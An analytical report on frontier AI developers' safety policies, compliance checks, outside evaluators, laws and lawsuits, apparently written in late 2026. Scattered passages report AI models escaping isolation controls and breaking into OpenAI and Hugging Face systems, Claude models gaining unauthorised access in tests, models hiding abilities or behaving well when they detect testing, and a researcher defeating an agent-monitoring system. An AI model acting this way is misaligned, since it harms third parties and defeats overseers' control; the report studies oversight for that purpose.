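The 2023 respondents also supported chief risk officers, internal audit teams and board risk committees, all of which are familiar in banking. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee, though Anthropic's board now has one too. Given the respondents' support, disagreement among specialists is a poor excuse for these gaps. The companies could fill them with existing practices, which may be why the imaginary best policy scored 75% for governance, compared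 with a median of 20%.

### How far to trust the scores

A company may do more than its policy mentions. In 2022 Anthropic described research on testing models for unexpected harms, but it got no marks for looking for unknown risks because its policy didn't promise to continue such tests. Stelling and colleagues counted research papers and system cards in their 2024 ratings, but later decided that a paper might describe a one-off experiment and that counting everything would favour companies that publish a lot.

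Scoring only written commitments makes sense if the purpose is to find out what companies have promised. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit. It may still have internal auditors, but it could dismiss them without breaking its policy. Written commitments also matter because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The law may lead companies to promise less, and a low public score is one of the few things discouraging that.

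A good score can also mislead, because a company may not follow its policy. xAI promised in its policy to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Catching this requires examining what companies do, as one study did when it checked their conduct against the commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

A company may keep to a policy that is itself reckless. Suppose a rival of Kestrel's developer announced that it would accept a 1 in 10 chance each year of an event that kills a thousand people. It could score the same as Kestrel's developer on the criteria for defining a risk tolerance, even though Kestrel's developer set a limit a thousand times stricter. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good.

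The weights are also open to objection because they are a matter of judgement, and the ranking depends on them. If we drop governance and average the other three groups, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 falls from third place to fifth. But scores would stay low however the four groups were weighted. The highest score for any group was Anthropic's 49% for governance, so no company could reach 50% overall. Changing the weights of individual criteria could make a bigger difference. For example, Anthropic would score 90% if only whistleblower protection counted.

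The median also depends on which companies are included. Stelling and colleagues left out six others, including Mistral, that had promised at Seoul to publish a policy but had not done so. Scoring each of them as zero would lower the median from 18% to about 14%.

It is harder to say whether standards from aviation or nuclear power suit AI. Three of the study's six authors helped write the framework that adapted those standards, so they had already endorsed their use. Rules about who should make decisions and who should check them seem easy to transfer, because they don't depend on how an aeroplane or a chatbot works. Rules that require a company to prove its risk is below a limit are harder to transfer, because aviation has decades of crash records and nobody has comparable data on attacks with AI-designed weapons.

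But a company can state a limit without such data, just as a family can decide how much it is willing to lose on an investment before knowing how the market will behave. The low marks for not stating a limit therefore seem fair, but those for not showing that safeguards keep the risk within it may penalise companies for not doing something nobody yet knows how to do.

The comparison with other industries could also make the criteria too lenient, so even a policy that scored 100% might not be good enough. An AI model might deliberately hide an ability during a test, a problem that inspectors don't face with a nuclear reactor. Engineers have made flying safer by studying crashes, but a severe enough AI catastrophe would leave no opportunity to do that.

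### Where the rankings differ

Both the SaferAI study and the AI Safety Index put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both put xAI last among the five most advanced companies. The SaferAI study scored Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%) almost equally, whereas the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at policies, while the others also considered things like safety research. Meta's policy contains concrete scenarios of how someone could misuse a model, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The difference in scope probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the index's reviewers graded safety frameworks separately and still put Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C−). These reviewers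 were writing later and may have seen newer versions of the policies. They may also have valued different things.

The one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. Raising a policy's mark on a typical criterion from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to its total, so a slightly more generous scorer could have reversed their order by raising the marks on three criteria. The agreement about first and second place is more convincing, because the two assessors used different methods. But they share many ideas about good safety practice, and someone with other priorities might rank a different policy first.

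### Whose standards these are

A high score would show that a company agrees with specialists in severe risk, but not that it has addressed what most people worry about. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies cover four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. Job loss isn't among them, so a company could score very well on their scale without mentioning it.

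Public input into the limit on risk counts for very little. One criterion asks whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it sets its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10%, for drawing on research and industry forums, and every other company got zero. Under the weights used, this criterion is worth less than 1 point out of 100. If Kestrel's developer convened its forum of 200 citizens and adopted whatever limit they chose, its score would rise by about 0.9 points at most. Alder, the invented company that consulted citizens and then skipped its tests, would still score slightly higher than Birch if their policies were otherwise equal, because the assessors wouldn't score conduct.

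The AI Safety Index comes closer to everyday concerns, since 9 of its 37 indicators are about current harms. A parent who wants to know how a chatbot treats teenagers could learn a little from the current harms grade, but that one letter covers many different problems. In July, for example, the reviewers used this area to bring up the companies' growing military work.

Specialists and the public agree more about oversight. Few of the Americans Anthropic surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. On Stelling and colleagues' governance criteria, companies score higher if they let someone other than their own managers check those decisions, and most scored about 20%.

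## Whether companies keep to their policies and how outsiders can check

A policy's score reflects what a company has promised. Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether the company keeps those promises, because most of its safety work is not public. The broadest attempt to measure compliance covers promises that companies made to the White House, in most cases before they had safety policies.

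### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Among other things, they promised to have people try to make their models misbehave, to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They answered each question for each company using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

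The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They may be more careful, but they are also large companies that publish a lot about their models, and publishing more raises a company's score.

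Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds, the average can't be higher than 21%.

The eleven companies may still have protected their models, because the scores measure only what companies disclose. A developer that keeps its weights on a secure network but tells nobody would score zero, while one that publishes a good description of security measures that its staff often ignore would get full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and that too much openness about security could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three security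 indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got 100% for helping people identify AI-generated pictures and sound, but many of them don't make models that produce either. The researchers also gave companies credit for a good step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect.

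Compliance is hard to check partly because the commitments are vague. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would count as success. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, and a public report on what the company has done after, say, six months. Readers could then at least tell whether a company had done nothing or had acted without disclosing it.

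### Late reports and broken rules

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety report more easily than whether it has protected a model well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 without a card in July and published one in August.

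Google's and OpenAI's answers both depend on labels that the companies chose. A publicly available model may do the same harm whether or not its maker calls it experimental. OpenAI's reason is better, because a model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little danger, but it would be more convincing if someone outside the company had agreed that the model was weaker.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its own safety policy during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy that described them, run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk to the safety of its models, which seems plausible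 for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities may miss a dangerous one. Anthropic changed the wording of its policy in three of the four cases.

A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably than before, though it still rated that risk no higher than "low". Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, as its policy requires when its safeguards differ from its descriptions of them. But for most of a year the company itself believed the filters were working as described, so even a careful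 reader of its documents would have believed the same.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level against the model acting contrary to its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, that the framework's wording had been ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

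The dispute is over what a sentence written by OpenAI means. If the company can decide the meaning after the release, it will rarely be in breach. A court might read the sentence differently, but only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, told TheWrap in September 2026 that he was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety (*OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*).

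### Five ways to check

Outsiders have several ways of finding out what a company does. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Means of checking | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the company says it did | The company may leave things out or be mistaken |
| Procedural audit | Whether it followed its own steps | The auditor doesn't ask whether the steps worked |
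| External review | Whether its reasoning holds up | Reviewers start from the company's own account |
| Evaluators inside the company | How it works from day to day | They are there at the company's invitation |
| Legal powers | Whatever the law lets officials demand | They depend on the law's wording and on enforcement |

Published reports contain especially little detail about how companies use models before releasing them. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally to write code and do AI research, so a dangerous model could cause harm before it is released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that SB 53 requires developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of this risk, and that the EU's code calls for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies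 which facts to include.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose facts such as how long their models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If a developer let its model rewrite its own training code overnight and an engineer checked one change in twenty, an outsider would learn more from that fact than from several pages about the company's values. A developer may reasonably fear revealing its methods to rivals, so the researchers suggest that it publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They accept that some facts would embarrass a company however it shared them.

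A procedural audit lets an outsider check whether a company did what its published account says. Kestrel's auditor could confirm that the company tested forty students, hired its thirty testers and got the right signatures. He wouldn't ask whether a result of eleven workable plans against four should have stopped the release. Such an audit is still useful because it would catch a company that skipped its tests, as Alder did, and because anyone can understand the result.

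Employees can also report breaches. Anthropic investigates each report and updates its board quarterly. Under its policy, the company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material risk to safety, and it "may", but need not, tell the public. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, so outsiders could also learn of a breach from someone willing to speak.

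### Anthropic's external review, step by step

External review goes further than an audit because the reviewer can dispute the company's conclusions. Anthropic must arrange an external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A public version is significantly redacted if someone who has read only that version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the report's conclusions are right.

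Different people decide whether each of the two conditions for a review is met. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare a report significantly redacted, so a single officer can't avoid a review by denying that the redactions matter. But the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it decides that the model falls just short, the policy doesn't require a review, even though a second opinion would be most useful in a close call.

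The Trust can get round this by using its power to request a review. Anthropic has also arranged some reviews that its policy didn't require.

Anthropic then chooses the reviewers, in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. They must understand how AI tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. They also need a reason to be candid, so the company rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers continuing to hire them. This rule is sensible because the field has few other customers.

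Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It shares everything the law allows, though it may divide the sections among several reviewers. It expects to answer some follow-up questions and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. If Kestrel's developer followed this timetable and gave its board a report on 1 March, the reviewers would have it by 8 March and the public could read their comments by about 7 April.

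By then the officers would have made their decision, so a critical review could only change what the company does next. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require that order.

The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, say where they disagree, and suggest how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether a hidden passage matters to one of their disagreements. They can't publish confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

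For its 2025 review of a pilot Anthropic report, METR had much better access than outside testers used to get. It saw unredacted internal material, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. METR was bound by non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and had no formal assurance that those findings would inform release decisions.

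METR also reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the models. The report only summarised the results, so ordinary readers had to take Anthropic's word for them, but METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with the company. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if the changes materially affected its opinion.

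### METR moves in

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

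Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material, and details of its models' architecture from METR. It can also require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Suppose METR concluded that part of a new model's design made its reasoning harder to monitor, and Anthropic removed the passage that explained why. METR could still publish its conclusion and say that Anthropic had removed the main reason for it. Readers couldn't check the argument, but they would know that there was a problem and roughly how serious METR thought it was, which is much better than hearing nothing. The ban on seeing the architecture could be a greater obstacle, because METR can't warn about a danger it had no chance to notice.

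Days before publishing *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about losing trade secrets. The later article cites one person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement of METR's access, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access.

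Most of Anthropic's evaluators get less than METR does. The company is building three tiers of access:

- **Lowest:** evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.
- **Middle:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public.
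- **Highest:** evaluators have similar publication rights and work with an employee's access. Only METR has reached this tier.

The arrangement for SecureBio is the weakest part of the scheme. Biological weapons are among the dangers that safety policies treat most seriously, yet SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on them, can publish only what Anthropic approves. Some caution is right, but a ban on publishing dangerous details would have been enough. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

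Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. He argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have had their practices examined for decades, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the announcement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

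Krell is right that six people will miss things, but a bigger difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Experts who spoke to Reuters were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Even if METR is entirely honest, it knows that a company can invite a more lenient reviewer next time. METR's freedom to publish partly offsets this, because it could announce that Anthropic had cut off its access, and Anthropic would have to explain why.

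Letting outsiders see what employees see also creates a security risk. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a serious leak would give every company a reason to refuse outsiders this access.

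It is too early to say what the six evaluators will find. METR has published two reviews of the August report since the announcement, but Anthropic had finished that report before it announced the new access. Shorter visits give a better idea of what evaluators can discover inside a company. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and he found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described a similar exercise at OpenAI with a similar result. Neither company seems to have known about these weaknesses, so neither is likely to have published them in a safety report.

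### What the law adds

An evaluator invited by a company can publish a damning report but can't make the company act on it. Legal powers are stronger because a company can't withdraw them if it dislikes the findings. So far, American states have mostly used their powers to require companies to provide information.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so publicity about a violation may well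 hurt the company more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A shorter deadline may make reports less accurate, but officials have a better chance of limiting the damage from an escaped model if they learn of it after three days rather than two weeks.

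Neither law assigns an official to approve models before release, so a developer could meet the duty to follow its own policy even if that policy was reckless.

The federal government has relied on companies' cooperation. President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models in June 2026, and officials completed it by the August deadline. Semafor reported that the White House wouldn't say whether it planned to publish the framework, and that companies it hadn't briefed might have to decide whether to take part without seeing it. If the framework isn't published, outsiders can't check whether companies have followed it.

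A second agreement followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), says it also covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has the same basic weakness as the 2023 commitments, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. However, asking a company to name its external auditor is more useful than asking whether it has been protecting children.

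### Eight states sue OpenAI

A voluntary statement can still have legal consequences if a company uses it to win customers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the attorneys general accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

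OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) quotes its spokesperson telling The Verge that "no system is perfect". The company also offered to work with the states on realistic rules for the whole industry. The states haven't yet proved anything in court, and all of their examples may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, which monitors children's technology, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

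To win under SB 53, California would have to show that OpenAI departed from its own framework. In their lawsuits, the states can instead argue under consumer protection law that OpenAI misled the public, whatever the framework says. They can also raise harms that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to depend on it. The lawsuits may also force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which would show more about its testing than any system card.

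Besides fines, the states want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced testing until the company has added safeguards. None of the statutes described above sets a condition for developing a model, but the attorneys general are in effect asking judges to set one.

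Courts seem poorly suited to that task. A judge would have to decide what counts as showing that a model is aligned, but specialists disagree about this, and eight state courts could reach eight different answers. Courts are much better placed to decide whether a particular claim about testing was true. The threat to OpenAI is still serious. In August 2026, Meta settled claims over social media and teenagers for $18 billion and agreed to add stronger protections.

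### What British legislators find missing

Britain has a respected public body for testing AI, the AI Security Institute, but developers work with it voluntarily. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators can't test a model before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk.

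Two months later, on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed report, *Guardrails for Growth*, after hearing from developers and their former employees. According to *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the evidence, developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release an unsafe model. The committee also heard that each company uses its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking out.

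The committee lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Four concern getting information about developers and their models: officials have no legal right of access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, companies don't have to report incidents and near misses, and whistleblowers lack protection. Three concern stopping a danger: there are too few controls on training and internal use, no compulsory safety assessment before a high-risk release, and no power to halt unsafe work. The other three are a lack of definitions of unacceptable harm and risk, weak safeguards for models that developers can't recall once people have copied them, and poor routes to compensation.

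Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly fills the first group of gaps at one company, but it doesn't address the second, because METR can't halt a training run. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could demand independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a release. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept.

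Under this plan, Kestrel's developer could no longer choose its own limit of 1 in 10,000. If ministers set the limit at 1 in 100,000, the regulator could keep Kestrel off the British market until the company had cut its residual risk by more than two thirds. The regulator would have far less control over a company that trained its models in California and kept them there for its own use. The committee also calls for an international convention on AI. Without one, Britain would have to depend on other governments to inspect that work and, if necessary, stop it.

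## How objections and incidents have changed the policies

Until a government can block a release, outsiders who dislike a safety policy have to persuade the company to change it. Anthropic and OpenAI both made large changes in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much outsiders influenced them. Companies also react to their rivals and to their own accidents, and a change that follows a complaint might have happened without it.

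### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, includes filters for dangerous requests, limits on access and protection against theft. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

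Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But some stricter measures, including a security standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing a model's weights, are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

GovAI compared the two texts and found other changes. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. GovAI suggests the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. Five months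 later, Constantin reports, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. Those break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they make it harder to excuse Anthropic for not explaining the removals.

The old promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, so many readers probably missed it.

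Version 3.0 therefore changed the starting point more than the principle. The table shows what Kestrel's developer would do under each approach if it had no clear lead over the maker of the rival model Osprey.

| What it knows about Osprey's safeguards | Old approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| They are strong | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| They are weak | Strong safeguards, unless it uses the exception | Weaker safeguards |
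| It can't tell | Strong safeguards | Weaker safeguards |

The bottom row may matter most, because developers keep much of their security work secret. A developer that can't see what its rival is doing is free to do less under the new approach, whereas the old one required it to be careful.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic attributes the change to its own experience, not to outside objections. Its main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because a developer that pauses alone can fall behind a less careful one. Suppose Kestrel's developer is three months ahead of Osprey's and needs six months to finish a safeguard. If it pauses alone, Osprey's less careful developer ends up three months ahead, but if both pause, the gap doesn't change. Anthropic also argues that if it fell behind, it would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

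This argument has force, but it relies on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development. Every developer can believe that about itself, and that belief supports what a commercial company would want to do anyway.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but hardly anyone is persuaded when it's unclear whether a model has crossed one. It also thought the political climate had turned against regulation.

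Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. According to GovAI, he acknowledged that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a strong reason not to declare it. That is a real problem, but dropping the pause hasn't removed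 the ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR still disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing it to build better filters, because staff had to treat them as a condition of launching new models. This weakens its case for replacing some of those conditions with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which it will grade its own progress. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Public goals can motivate people, but a team that can't launch its product until a filter works has a much stronger reason to finish it than a team that will have to report a missed goal.

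### What the critics got

GovAI's assessment gives the personal views of two of its researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund. They disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because it is honest, and they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports partly make up for the loss of the promise.

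Williams and Freund also explain that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the industry's risk unacceptable while defending another release won't have the same effect, they say. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, so this loss worries them less than it worries others.

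A later event complicates the assumption that a company can't stop. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and Anthropic evidently thought it could manage the delay. But the old promise could have required a pause with no end date, which is a much greater demand.

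Other critics were less forgiving. Some complained that Anthropic had let its promise look more binding than it was. Others argued that the promise really had been stronger than the company now suggested, and that Anthropic had broken it. Overselling a promise and breaking one are both reasons to trust the next commitment less.

Anthropic didn't restore the promise. It clarified in version 3.1 that it was still free to pause, but didn't commit to doing so. Critics may have had more success with oversight. By mid-March, Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because the policy required independent review of Risk Reports only under narrow conditions. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review.

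The criticism may have helped bring about the amendment, which came after it and addresses the complaint fairly directly. However, Anthropic was already running trials of external review in February, so it might have made the change anyway. Williams and Freund also suggested that the board approve the release of models above some level of capability. Under the July version, two officers can still make most of these decisions without the board's approval. Anthropic gave its critics another way to start a review, but it did not give them the pause or a new veto.

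### OpenAI's accident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down to measure the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

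The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which mainly governed release. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Astra was the first model at that level, but a different unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore have followed its release rule and still had the accident. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

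On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That seems about half right. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two causes: the incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The timing of particular steps helps to show which cause prompted which.

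The incident clearly led OpenAI to immediately stop running its most advanced models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, because Astra might be rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the existing framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. In that respect the framework worked as intended. OpenAI probably would have tightened its rules for Astra without the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not its rules for models that it considered less dangerous.

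OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the models its staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Under the new rules, it monitors all reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they must pause the work.

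Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which slightly overstates it because OpenAI also uses its computers for other things. Monitoring still takes a lot of computing power on an ongoing basis, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a measure that took less.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and changed how it sells its strongest models. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

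### A framework in pieces

A second, smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

On 28 September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity is safe enough. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The guidelines also cover how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. This goes well beyond the old framework, because a developer would have to make its argument before continuing to train, not only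 before releasing the model. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

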